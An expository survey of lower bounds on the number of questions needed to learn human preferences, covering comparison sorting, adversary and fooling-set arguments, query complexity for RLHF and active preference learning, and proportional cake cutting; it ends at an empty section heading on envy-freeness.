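# Lower bounds on the questions needed to elicit human preferences

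## What does a lower bound on the number of questions say, and how is one proved?

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them. Auctioneers do it with bidders, election officials with voters, and AI companies with the people they pay to compare chatbot answers. Each question takes somebody's time, and two branches of theoretical computer science study how few questions are enough. In the first, query complexity, a query is one question of a permitted form, such as "do you prefer A or B?", and the query complexity of a task is the number of queries the best procedure needs on its hardest input. The second, communication complexity, which Andrew Yao introduced in 1979, counts the bits (yes-or-no symbols) that the parties must exchange, whatever form their messages take.

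A lower bound is a proof that no procedure can succeed with fewer than a stated number of queries or bits, whereas an upper bound is a procedure that succeeds with a stated number. Lower bounds are usually much harder to establish because the proof has to cover procedures that nobody has thought of yet. Erickson (2009), in *Lower Bounds*, points out that the phrase "all algorithms" has no formal definition, so anyone proving such a bound must first fix a model that specifies which questions the procedure may ask and how to count them. The usual model counts each question as one unit and ignores computation, so the bound holds even for a questioner with unlimited computing power. A cleverer AI system cannot beat the bound unless it already has information about the person that the model leaves out.

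AI is one reason for the current interest in these bounds. Value learning means inferring an AI system's goals from human judgments or behaviour. In the common method, training from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs and a reward model learns from their choices to score any output. The system is then trained further to produce outputs with high scores. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, treat the human as a comparison oracle, which takes two pieces of behaviour and returns a (noisy) preference. They count questions to the human separately from the system's own practice runs. Their procedure keeps track of every scoring rule that still roughly fits the answers so far, and it asks the human only when those rules differ on the current case. The number of human judgments then depends on how complicated the true scoring rule is and how closely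 the system must match it, not on how many practice runs the system needs.

### Terms and notation

Three kinds of question recur in this field. A comparison query asks which of two options a person prefers. A value query asks exactly how much an option or bundle is worth to the person. A demand query asks which bundle the person would buy at stated prices. A person's valuation is the function that gives the worth of every possible bundle or share.

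A procedure is adaptive if it chooses each question based on earlier answers, rather than following a fixed list as a printed questionnaire does. Any deterministic adaptive procedure can be drawn as a decision tree. The questioner starts at the root, asks the question written there, follows the branch for the answer, and repeats this until reaching a leaf, which is labeled with the result. The worst-case number of questions is the length of the longest path from the root to a leaf.

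A randomised procedure tosses coins to decide what to ask. *A Framework for Ruling Out Quantum Speedups* (2026) defines it as a probability distribution over decision trees, with an error of at most 1/3 on every input. The 1/3 is a convention, and any constant below 1/2 would do, since repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer reduces the error while multiplying the number of questions by a constant. The expected number of questions can mean an average over the coin tosses for the hardest possible person, or an average over a population of people. *Improved Average Complexity for Comparison-Based Sorting* (2017), for example, averages over all n! orders of n items.

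For large problems, researchers usually care about how fast the number of questions grows rather than its exact value. The number is O(n log n) if, once n is large, it is at most some constant times n log n, Ω(n log n) if it is at least some positive constant times n log n, and Θ(n log n) if it is both. Logarithms here are to base 2.

### Learning, choosing and checking

Choosing well for people does not require knowing all their preferences. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a collector who would pay $100 for a complete set of items but at most $50 for anything less, and a rival bidder who would pay at most $50 for the whole set. Any split that denies the collector the full set is worth at most $50 to each bidder, so the auctioneer can give the collector everything without asking more questions. With 20 items there are more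 than a million bundles, and the auctioneer never learns what either bidder would pay for most of them.

Confirming a proposed result is a different task from finding one. It requires a certificate, which *Near-Optimal Separations of Certificate Complexity from Randomized and Quantum Query Complexity* (2026) defines as a partial set of answers that fixes the result regardless of the remaining answers.

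An example with ten options and one person shows how much the number of questions needed can differ. The figures below are exact for a deterministic adaptive questioner who may ask only comparison queries.

| Task | Comparisons to find the answer | Comparisons to confirm a correct proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Rank all ten options | 22 | 9 |
| Name the favourite | 9 | 9 |
| Name any option in the better half | 5 | 5 |

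To confirm a ranking, the questioner compares each option with the next one down. Those nine answers determine the order of every other pair. All nine are needed, because if the questioner skipped one, those two neighbours could be in either order. Confirming the favourite takes as many questions as finding it.

Practical procedures often mix the three tasks. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) looks for a lottery over m options that all n people would accept. One of its algorithms learns only a few people's preferences in detail and then checks its proposals with everyone. The checking takes O(nm log n) queries in expectation, while the lower bound grows only in proportion to n when m is modest. The remaining gap is in the repeated checking.

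### Counting leaves

Ten options have 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings. A procedure that can find any of them needs a separate leaf for each in its tree of yes-or-no answers, and a tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves. So 21 comparisons are too few (2^21 = 2,097,152), but 22 might be enough (2^22 = 4,194,304). The bound is log2(10!), about 21.8, rounded up. If all rankings are equally likely, every procedure also needs at least about 21.8 comparisons on average. For n options, the same argument gives a lower bound of Ω(n log n) comparisons.

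Proving that 22 comparisons are enough requires a procedure that sorts the items with that many. Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, note that a sorting method published by Ford and Johnson in 1959 meets the counting bound exactly for up to 11 items. For 12 items the counting bound is 29, but a computer search by Wells in the 1960s showed that 30 comparisons are needed. Stober and Weiß extended such searches to 16, 17 and 18 items, which need 46, 50 and 54 comparisons, one more than the counting bound in each case.

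Counting gives a much weaker bound for finding the favourite. There are only ten possible favourites, so the bound is log2(10) rounded up, which is four. Four questions are enough if the questioner may ask any yes-or-no question, such as Erickson's example of numbering the options and asking whether the best one's number is odd. A proof that more than four comparisons are needed therefore has to use the fact that each question only compares options.

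### Arguing from an adversary

An adversary is an imagined respondent who has no settled preferences and answers each question as unhelpfully as possible, while keeping at least one ranking consistent with all the answers so far. If the questioner stops while two rankings that require different verdicts are still possible, the adversary adopts the one that makes the questioner's verdict wrong. An honest person with that ranking would have given the same answers, so the procedure fails for them too.

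To make finding the favourite as hard as possible, the adversary numbers the options 1 to 10 and always prefers the higher number. Each comparison produces one loser, so after eight comparisons at least two options remain unbeaten. Whichever option the questioner then names as the favourite, the adversary can move a different unbeaten option to the top. This is consistent with every earlier answer because that option never lost. So nine comparisons are necessary, and going through the list while keeping the best option so far uses exactly nine.

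Barrington (2016), in *Sorting and Decision Trees*, restates the ranking bound in the same way. The adversary always gives the answer that leaves more rankings possible, so no question rules out more than half of those remaining. After 21 questions, at least two of the 3,628,800 rankings are still possible.

Five comparisons are enough to find an option from the better half of ten, because they identify the best of any six options, which beats five others. Four are not enough, because the questioner can then know of at most four options below the one chosen, and the adversary can place the other five above it. A randomised questioner needs far fewer comparisons if some risk of error is acceptable. It can draw two options at random and take the preferred one, which is in the worse half only if both are, and this has probability 2/9. With a million options, a deterministic questioner needs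 500,000 comparisons, while the randomised one still needs only one and fails about a quarter of the time.

By contrast, a deterministic fixed list must include all 45 pairs of options, even if the aim is only to find the person's favourite. If it omitted a pair, those two might be the person's top two, and no other answer would reveal which comes first.

Such proofs are easy to get wrong. OpenDSA, an online textbook, describes the "necessary fallacy" of assuming that every procedure must do what a familiar one does. For example, the obvious way to find a person's second favourite of ten options is to find the favourite in nine comparisons and then the best of the rest in eight, 17 in all. A knockout tournament needs only 12. It also takes nine comparisons to find the winner, but the second favourite must have lost to the winner. Since the winner plays at most four matches, three more comparisons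 are enough to find the second favourite among the losers of those matches.

### Two people and a fooling set

The fooling set is a basic tool for proving lower bounds when two people each hold part of the information. Suppose Alice and Bob have each privately marked three films as acceptable or not, and want to know whether their lists are identical. Each has eight possible lists, so there are eight situations in which the lists match. Suppose the exchange of messages is exactly the same when both hold list S as when both hold a different list, T. Now give Alice S and Bob T. Each can act only on their own list and the messages they have received, so each sends the same messages as before. The exchange therefore ends in the same verdict, "identical", which is now false.

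So the eight matching situations need eight different exchanges, and the verdict "different" needs at least a ninth. Three bits allow only eight exchanges, so the task takes at least four bits. Four are enough, because Alice can send her list and Bob can reply with the verdict. The eight situations form a fooling set, meaning that they all have the same right verdict, but for any two of them, combining Alice's list from one with Bob's list from the other gives a different verdict in at least one of the two ways. For n films the task takes exactly n+1 bits, as *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games* (Leach, 2026) shows for strings of n bits.

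The bound covers only deterministic procedures. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, notes that a constant number of bits is enough if Alice and Bob share random coin tosses. For instance, they can use the tosses to pick a random subset of the films, and Alice reports whether she accepts an odd or an even number of the films in it. If their lists differ, Bob gets the opposite answer from his own list half the time. Two such reports, each on a new random subset, and Bob's verdict take three bits in total, however many films there are, and detect a difference with probability 3/4.

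Shared coin flips help little when two people need to find out whether any of n films is acceptable to both. Computer scientists call this the disjointness problem, and even randomised procedures need Ω(n) bits of communication to solve it. Roughgarden calls this the one result to remember from the field, because researchers prove many other bounds, including some for dividing bundles of goods, by showing that a procedure that solved their own problem with little communication would yield one that did the same for disjointness. Proofs against randomised procedures often use a lemma of Yao's, by which it is enough to find one probability distribution over inputs on which every deterministic procedure that uses little communication errs too often.

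### Why queries and bits can disagree

Finding a person's favourite among ten options takes nine comparisons, but only four bits if the person can send any message, since they can name the option. This freedom does not help with a full ranking. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) observes that a ranking of m options contains log(m!) bits of information, so any way of communicating it takes Ω(m log m) bits.

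The four-bit figure also assumes that the person already knows their favourite. Communication complexity gives the parties unlimited computing power, and Brânzei and Nisan (2017), in *Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting*, assume that each player knows their own valuation. A person who can find their favourite only by comparing options two at a time still has to make the nine comparisons in their head, and the bit count doesn't include those.

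When answers are numbers, the discrepancy can be reversed. Cake cutting is the problem of fairly dividing a good among people who value its parts differently. Its standard queries ask what a piece is worth to someone, or where to cut so that a piece has a given worth. *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected $\varepsilon$-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) allows answers to be exact real numbers and counts only the queries. An exact real number may have infinitely many digits, so one answer can carry more information than any finite message. Leach proves that two people who each hold an infinite string of bits have no protocol for deciding whether the strings are equal, yet one exact answer from each would reveal both strings. Leaf counting also fails here, because it relies on each question having a limited number of possible answers.

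If an approximately fair division is good enough, answers can be rounded, which restores the link between queries and bits. *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents* (2023) relies on the fact that a query procedure then yields a communication protocol of similar length, so a lower bound in bits implies one in queries. If a task needs B bits and each rounded answer fits into b bits, every procedure needs at least B/b queries. A lower bound in queries does not imply a similar one in bits. For example, finding the favourite of ten options takes nine comparisons, although four bits are enough to name it.

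### What a lower bound leaves open

The figure of 22 comparisons assumes that every ranking is possible. Fewer are needed if preferences are single-peaked. For example, a person choosing among ten thermostat settings might have an ideal setting and like the others less the further they are from it in either direction. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes a way to elicit such preferences, which is to compare the two ends of the scale, rank the less preferred one last, and repeat with the remaining settings. This takes nine comparisons, and counting shows that nine is the minimum, since there are 2^9 single-peaked rankings of ten settings. An AI system with good prior knowledge of what people tend to want may likewise need far fewer questions than the general bound, but only if that knowledge is right. If a person's preferences have two peaks, the nine-question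 procedure still returns a single-peaked ranking, which is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the answers.

The definition of success matters just as much. A proof that a full ranking takes 22 comparisons is not evidence that acting well also takes 22, though bounds on learning are easy to misread this way.

Many of the bounds also assume a human-judgment oracle, an idealised person who gives a fixed answer to any question, and count each question as one query, however hard it is to think about. Real respondents get tired and contradict themselves, and noisy answers generally increase the number of questions needed. A bound such as Ω(n log n) also doesn't give the number of questions needed for any particular n, since the constant factor may be small. A worst-case bound guarantees only that some possible person would require that many questions. Estimating how common such people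 are requires data about actual preferences.

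## How many comparisons does it take to learn one person's values?

Learning a person's values takes very few questions when only one trade-off is unknown. Stanford's course materials *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give the example of medical diagnosis, where a missed disease and a false alarm are both bad but not equally so. Suppose a doctor puts weight w on catching disease and 1 − w on sparing healthy people a false alarm, with w between 0 and 1. The questioner asks the doctor to choose between two improvements to a screening test, one that catches 10 more sick patients and one that spares 10 more healthy people. If the doctor prefers the first, w is above 0.5. The next question can test whether w is above 0.75 by offering a choice between catching 5 more sick patients and sparing 15 more healthy people.

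This is binary search, in which each answer halves the range where w can lie, so seven answers shrink it to 1/128, narrower than 0.01. Six are not enough for every doctor, because six answers have only 64 possible outcomes, and 64 intervals of width 0.01 cover only 64% of the range. In general, accuracy ε takes about log₂(1/ε) questions, so each extra decimal place requires three or four more.

### Ten weights instead of one

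Most choices involve more than one trade-off. In a common model, a person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of d features, such as the size, location and price of a flat. Doubling all the weights changes no answer, so comparisons never reveal their overall scale, and one feature, such as price, has to serve as the unit.

Suppose this leaves ten unknown weights, each between 0 and 1, and the questioner wants to locate each within an interval of width 0.1. Each weight has ten possible intervals, so there are 10^10 distinguishable weight vectors. Counting the leaves of the decision tree, as for rankings, gives a lower bound of log2(10^10) ≈ 33.2 bits, or 34 questions. For d weights and accuracy ε, there are (1/ε)^d vectors and the bound is d log2(1/ε). Binary search on one weight at a time takes four questions per weight, or 40 in all, so a better method could save at most six questions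 in the worst case.

Ranking ten options took 22 comparisons and gave no information about an eleventh. Forty questions about weights give an approximate value for every option that the features describe, including options nobody has thought of yet. This efficiency depends entirely on the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of known features. Where that assumption roughly holds, the number of comparisons can be small in practice too. In a driving-simulator experiment that Stanford cites, a car that initially drove erratically kept to its lane after 30 comparisons and avoided collisions after 70.

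### Answers that are sometimes wrong

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability 0.25, independently each time. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit of information. Even an observer who knew the person's weights exactly would be uncertain about the answer, because they wouldn't know whether the person had erred. That uncertainty is 0.25 × log2(1/0.25) + 0.75 × log2(1/0.75), or about 0.81 bits, so an answer carries at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits about the person's values.

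Each answer provides at most 0.189 bits, whatever the earlier answers were, so adaptive questioning cannot exceed this limit. Fixing the ten weights takes 33.2 bits, so a questioner who wants to be almost certain of the result needs at least 33.2 / 0.189, or about 176, answers, which is about five times as many as without noise.

Repeating each question and taking the majority answer can correct occasional slips, but it takes far more answers than necessary. Getting all 40 majorities right with 95% probability requires asking each question about 33 times, for a total of 1,320 answers. Procedures that update a probability for every possible weight after each answer, and choose each question to split the total probability in half, come much closer to the bound. Both methods require the slips to be independent, because repetition does not correct a mistake that the person makes every time.

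### Near-ties and the Bradley–Terry model

A constant error rate is unrealistic, because people rarely misreport which of two options they prefer when one is far better but are close to guessing when the two are almost equal. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which most work on reward models uses, accounts for this. In it, a person chooses the first option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the first option's utility minus the second's.

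| Gap in utility | Chance of choosing the better option | Answers needed for a 95% reliable majority | Information about the size of the gap, relative to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,080 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 73% | 11 | 79% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 | 2.7% |

The third column shows why near-ties take many answers to resolve. When the gap Δ is small, the better option wins with probability about 1/2 + Δ/4. The share of wins in n answers fluctuates by about 1/(2√n), and the questioner can tell which option is better only once this fluctuation is smaller than Δ/4. That requires at least about 4/Δ² answers, so a gap ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many.

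The last column shows Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown number. For one Bradley–Terry answer, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. It is greatest at p = 0.5, so an answer about a near-tie reveals the most about the size of the gap. Near-ties still take many answers to settle because finding the sign of a tiny gap requires measuring it very precisely. An answer about a lopsided pair settles the order at once, and further answers about that pair reveal almost nothing.

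Near-ties also make the number of answers needed to learn a person's weights grow faster as the permitted error ε shrinks. With a constant 25% error rate, the number of answers is still proportional to log(1/ε). Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, binary search closes in on questions where the person is nearly indifferent between the options, so later questions take more answers to resolve. The number of answers then grows like 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it.

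### Bounds that cover every procedure

Statisticians use minimax bounds to show that no cleverer procedure avoids this. These bounds limit how well any procedure can do on the person whose values are hardest for it to learn. Two standard methods for proving them are named after Robert Fano and Patrice Assouad.

Fano's method starts with M imaginary people whose weights are so far apart that an accurate estimate for one would be wrong for all the others. An accurate estimate therefore identifies which of them is answering. By Fano's inequality, a questioner who has gathered I bits of information fails to identify the person with probability at least 1 − (I + 1)/log2(M). In the example with ten weights and a 25% error rate, a questioner who may fail one time in ten still needs about 29 bits, and so at least 154 answers.

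Assouad's method breaks the problem into d yes-or-no questions, one for each weight. The prover starts with a set of weights and moves each one up or down by δ, which gives 2^d hypothetical people. The questioner has to work out which way most of the weights moved. Under the Bradley–Terry model, changing the direction of one weight barely alters the probability of any answer, so an answer provides information about that direction only in proportion to δ². If the squared feature differences in each comparison add up to at most 1, one answer provides only about δ² bits about all d directions combined. Working out each direction takes a fixed amount of information, so the questioner needs on the order of d/δ² answers.

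If each of d weights is off by δ, the straight-line distance between the estimated and true weight vectors is δ√d. Measured this way, the error after n answers is on the order of d/√n. Stanford describes a procedure for choosing comparisons that achieves this rate, under simplifying assumptions about how the language model works. Better questions can reduce the constant factor but cannot improve the rate in the worst case.

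### When the questioner does not choose the pairs

So far the questioner has been free to ask about any two options. In passive learning, the pairs arrive at random and the learner sees only the person's choices. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) show in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that learning passively can make the weights impossible to recover, even if every answer is correct.

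In their counterexample, more of every feature is better, and one option in every pair is better on all of them. For example, people looking for a flat might see only pairs in which one flat is larger, cheaper and closer to work. Everyone gives the same answers, whatever their weights, so a million answers reveal no more about those weights than one does. The learner can still perfectly predict a person's answers to further pairs of this kind. In general, without noise, predicting answers to new pairs from the same source takes a number of examples proportional to (m + log(1/δ))/ε, where m is the number of features, ε the permitted error rate and δ the permitted probability of failure. Good predictions on the usual pairs are therefore no evidence that the learner has the weights right, and wrong weights can produce wrong predictions when the person faces a real trade-off.

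Letting the learner choose the pairs, usually called active learning, solves this problem. Ge and colleagues give a procedure that tracks all the weight vectors that fit the answers so far and constructs two options whose comparison cuts that set roughly in half along one dimension. Without noise, it needs O(m log(√m/ε)) questions to get within distance ε of the true weights. This is again binary search, one dimension at a time, and the √m appears because small errors in many weights add up.

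Noise can help a passive learner. If the flat-hunters' answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, they will occasionally choose the worse flat, and how often they do so depends on how much they care about the differences. The frequency of mistakes therefore gives information about the weights that perfect answers would not, provided the model of the mistakes is right. Noise can also harm the learner when the source supplies only near-ties. Ge and colleagues prove that even predicting the person's true preferences can then take a number of answers exponential in 1/ε.

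When answers are noisy, the active procedure repeats each question and takes the majority answer. If the vote is too close to call, it stops searching in that dimension, since the true weights must then lie near the dividing line. Active questioning makes the weights recoverable, but near-ties still require many repetitions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the vote at the required precision differs from an even split by only about ε/(4√m), so each question needs on the order of m/ε² repetitions.

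It also assumes that the questioner can construct options with any features. This is easy when the options are hypothetical flats but hard when they are chatbot answers, because the questioner might need an answer that is more polite and less accurate by small, prescribed amounts.

### Choosing from a fixed pool

A more realistic questioner chooses which pairs to show people from an existing pool. Zhao and Jun (2026) study this case in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*. They aim to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair in the pool, using as few human labels as possible.

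In many earlier methods, the learner asks about the pair whose utility gap is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun point out that this can waste questions. If the learner estimates one gap at 5, give or take 3, and another at 0.2, give or take 1, the first estimate is less precise, but its sign is already clear, so the next question should be about the second pair. In their simplest procedure, the learner always asks about the pair whose range of plausible gaps extends furthest past zero on the side opposite the estimate.

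A small example shows how many labels this can save. Each pair tests one of d unknown weights, which all equal 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A method that reduces uncertainty evenly must measure every weight as precisely as the hardest one requires, which takes about d/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun's procedure quickly settles the easy weights and concentrates on the last, so it needs about d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 weights and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

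Their more elaborate procedure comes with the first instance-dependent guarantee for this problem, meaning one that depends on the actual person and pool rather than on the worst case. Each pair has a ratio, which is the squared uncertainty that a given allocation of questions would leave about the gap, divided by the square of the true gap. The main part of the number of questions needed is proportional to the largest ratio under the best possible allocation. A warm-up phase adds a number of questions that grows roughly with d², and it requires the learner to know in advance how lopsided the most lopsided pair might be.

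Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound. A reliable procedure must collect enough answers to rule out every hypothetical person who would order at least one pair differently from the person being asked, and the bound comes from the hypothetical person who is hardest to rule out. They do not show that this lower bound matches their upper bound, so "nearly optimal" is stronger than what they prove.

The experiments used three existing preference datasets, and each procedure selected which labels to reveal. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, the simple procedure predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five alternatives, including random selection. A standard method that doesn't use the labels already collected did well at first but then stopped improving. Another method, which always selects the closest-looking pair, improved slowly at first and later caught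 up. The experiments measured the reward model's accuracy, and it remains an open question whether a more accurate reward model produces a better chatbot.

### Hearing only the winner

People often pick one of several options, for example when they click on a search result. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) compares how many rounds a learner needs with this kind of feedback and with full rankings. In the paper's model, the person's utility for each option varies randomly from round to round around a fixed value. The learner shows the same options every round and must rank them by their fixed values, but is allowed to misorder options whose values differ by less than ε.

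If the person ranks all the options each time, the learner needs on the order of (V/ε²) × log(1/δ) rounds, where V is an upper limit on the variance of the noise and δ is the allowed probability of failure. If the person names only the winner, it needs on the order of V/(P_min × ε²) × log(1/δ) rounds, where P_min is the probability that the least-preferred option wins. For both kinds of feedback, Alovisetti and colleagues give procedures that match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

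The extra factor arises because the learner finds out about an option only when it wins, so comparing two unpopular options means waiting for both to win many times. In the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options, an option 7 units of utility below two equally good rivals wins about once in 2,200 rounds. Lowering its utility by one more unit makes the wait nearly three times as long.

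These lower bounds use a change of measure, a different technique from Fano's or Assouad's. The prover considers two imaginary people who answer almost identically but require different rankings. A procedure that is right for both with probability 1 − δ must gather enough evidence to distinguish them with that reliability, which explains the factor log(1/δ).

An earlier result by Saha and Gopalan seemed to show that the winner alone was enough, with about k/ε² questions for k options. But it measures errors on a scale where all bad options have values close to zero, so confusing two of them adds very little error. Both results can be right because they address different problems. A shop that wants to stock what people like can ignore the order of the bottom two products, but an AI developer who wants to know which of two rare and harmful outputs is worse should ask people to compare those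 two directly.

### Practice runs and human answers

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards and gradually improves its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. When the rewards come from human comparisons, the system needs both interactions with the environment, which are often easy to get, and answers from people. The procedure of Wang and colleagues asks people only when the remaining scoring rules disagree, and it has guarantees on both the number of interactions and the number of queries.

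For a small environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the guarantees are about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) human queries. Here α is the smallest slope of the function that converts a difference in reward into a probability of choice, and it is at most 1/4 under the Bradley–Terry model. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the guarantee for queries is at least 160 times the one for episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is a drawback if human queries are more expensive than episodes. Counting the two separately is useful when the environment is complicated but what people want in it is simple. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, d² replaces S²A² in the guarantee for queries, regardless of the number of states.

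*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound on the number of queries that depends on how clear the person's preferences are. In each round, the learner sees a situation and finds the best action under each preference model that still fits the data. If that action is the same under every model, the learner takes it without asking. Over T rounds, it makes on the order of min(T, d²/Δ²) queries, where d measures how complicated the preference models are and Δ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, that is about 10,000 queries, whether the system acts a million times or a billion. However, a single kind of situation with two almost equally good actions makes Δ tiny, and the bound then allows a query in every round. The paper also shows that the learner's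 total loss from imperfect actions is comparable to its loss if it saw the rewards directly.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* points the same way for longer tasks.

This 2025 paper proves the same guarantee on the number of runs for learning from preferences as for learning from a single score at the end of each run.

Noise is useful here as well. Wang and colleagues prove that if people always choose the better of two outcomes without error, the best policy can be impossible to determine. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. One policy always leads to B, and another leads to A or C with equal probability. Which policy is better depends on how much better A is than B, and error-free comparisons of single outcomes don't reveal that. Answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model do, because how often the person chooses each outcome depends on the size of the gap. Without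 such noise, the questioner would have to ask about gambles, such as B versus an equal chance of A or C.

### Must the cost grow exponentially with the range of rewards?

A comparison reveals little when one option is very likely to be preferred, and a wide range of rewards makes many comparisons this lopsided. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) describes the problem with a constant κ, which is 1 divided by the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the largest reward gap. If rewards lie between −S and S, κ grows like e^(2S) and is already above 22,000 at S = 5. Many guarantees for learning from preferences are proportional to κ. Until 2025, all known guarantees for training language models on comparisons collected during training grew exponentially with the range of rewards, and some researchers suspected this was unavoidable.

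Some methods can need a very large number of comparisons. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse one that favours answers whose quality is uncertain relative to a reference answer. Their example has one good answer, which is the reference, and two bad ones. The method's estimates of how the bad answers compare with the good one are uncertain, so it keeps producing the bad ones. But it then asks people to compare the bad answers with each other, which gives no information about the good one. With probability of at least 16%, the method keeps performing badly for a number of rounds that is exponential in the range of rewards divided by β, the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. When that ratio is 20, this is more than 200 million rounds.

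Comparing every new answer with one from the original model doesn't solve the problem. If the original model usually gives poor answers, both a good and an excellent new answer will beat them almost every time, so people's choices won't show which of the two new answers is better. Li and Yan prove that this method can also fail for an exponentially long time.

These lower bounds apply to particular methods, not to the task itself, and other methods don't need exponentially many comparisons. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) replace the opponent as the model improves. Training against a weak opponent is enough to produce a somewhat better model, which becomes the opponent in the next stage. Each stage gains at least a fixed amount of reward, so the number of stages is proportional to the range R. The comparisons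 also stay close enough to be informative. If preferences depend linearly on d known features, the total number of comparisons is at most about dR^7/ε², up to logarithmic and other factors.

A polynomial can still be large, though. R^7 is larger than e^R until R reaches about 21, and at a gap of 21 the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a person would choose the worse option less than once in a billion times. The result shows that exponential growth is avoidable, but it does not guarantee fewer comparisons for moderate ranges. In experiments on a language model with 8 billion parameters, the improvement was modest. After three rounds of training, the new method's answers beat those of the starting model 73.3% of the time on held-out prompts, compared with 72.4% and 73.0% for two existing methods. Another AI model, rather than people, judged the answers.

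Li and Yan's own solution compares answers from the current version of the model with answers from the previous one. In a simplified setting with a fixed list of possible answers, they prove that the total loss grows only polynomially with the range of rewards and every other parameter of the problem.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues show why the exponential constant κ need not matter in the long run. As their learner improves, both options it presents are close to the best one, so most of its questions are about near-ties, where each answer is most informative about the gap between the options. The constant therefore disappears from the term that dominates their bound on total loss after many rounds, and learning from preferences becomes as efficient as learning from rewards directly. The constant remains in a smaller term, so a learner that starts with no information about which options are good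 may still incur a large loss at the beginning.

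## How many questions does it take to divide a cake fairly?

Dividing a cake fairly requires information about several people's values, but not a full description of anyone's. The cake stands for any good that people can cut anywhere and whose parts differ, such as a plot of land or a day of broadcasting time. Mathematicians treat it as the interval from 0 to 1. Each person privately assigns a value to every part, and the whole cake is worth 1. The values of separate pieces add up, and a single point is worth nothing.

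Most research on the problem uses the Robertson–Webb model, which Jack Robertson and William Webb introduced in 1998. In an evaluation query, the cake version of a value query, a person says what an interval is worth to them. In a cut query, the person is given a starting point and a value, and says where a piece that begins there must end to have that value. Answers are exact, and calculations between queries don't count toward the total.

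Cut-and-choose, the familiar method for two people, takes one query of each kind, as Mehra and Psomas show in *On Hierarchies of Fairness Notions in Cake Cutting* (2025). Suppose the left half of the cake is chocolate and the right half vanilla, and Alice likes chocolate three times as much as vanilla. The questioner asks her where to cut the cake into two parts of equal value, and she answers 1/3. The questioner then asks Bob, who likes both flavours equally, how much he values the part to the left of that point. He answers 1/3, so he gets the right part and Alice gets the left. Alice values her part at half the cake and Bob values his at two thirds, so neither wants to swap.

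### Giving everyone at least 1/n

A division among n people is proportional if everyone values their own share at 1/n or more. In 1984, Shimon Even and Azaria Paz published a protocol that achieves this by repeated halving. With eight people, each person first marks the point that splits the cake into two parts they value equally. The questioner cuts at the fourth mark from the left. The four people who made the first four marks share the left part, and the others share the right part. Everyone values their own group's part at 1/2 or more.

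Everyone then marks the point in their group's part where the value to them, counted from the left end, reaches 1/4, and the questioner cuts each part at its second mark. A third round, with marks at 1/8, splits the pairs. Each round takes eight marks, so the questioner asks 24 cut queries in total. After seven cuts, everyone gets a single piece worth at least 1/8 to them. In general, the protocol takes about n log n marks, which is 10,240 for 1,024 people.

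No deterministic protocol can do better by more than a constant factor. Gerhard Woeginger and Jiří Sgall proved this for protocols that give each person a single piece, and Jeff Edmonds and Kirk Pruhs extended the proof to shares made of several pieces. In *An Ω(n log n) Randomized Lower Bound for Cutting a Cake* (May 2026), Arndt, Pruhs and Tran proved the same bound for randomised protocols that give each person a single piece.

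The proof uses a family of hard cases, due to Woeginger and Sgall, in which the people are secretly numbered from 1 to n. Each person's value lies in n tiny spots. The points where each person's value reaches 1/n form one cluster, the points where it reaches 2/n form a second, and so on. The order of the points within each cluster depends on the secret numbering. The only proportional division into single pieces gives person 1 the leftmost piece, person 2 the next, and so on, so the questioner has to discover the whole numbering.

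A cut query to one person about cluster i reveals only whether that person's number is below, equal to or above i. The exact position of the mark is otherwise random and adds no information about the numbering. The counting argument for sorting therefore applies, with three outcomes per question instead of two. There are n! numberings, so the average number of queries is at least log3(n!), which grows like n log n. Yao's lemma extends this bound to randomised protocols. For eight people, the bound is about 9.7 queries, compared with the 24 used by Even and Paz's protocol.

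These bounds count all queries, and the number of cuts alone can be lower. Even and Paz conjectured that no deterministic protocol could use only O(n) cuts, and Robertson and Webb said they would bet against any substantial improvement on n log n. However, *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Gasarch, 2026) reports a new proportional protocol by Arndt, Moseley, Im and Pruhs that uses only O(n) cuts, though it also asks O(n²) evaluation queries.

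### Ruling out envy

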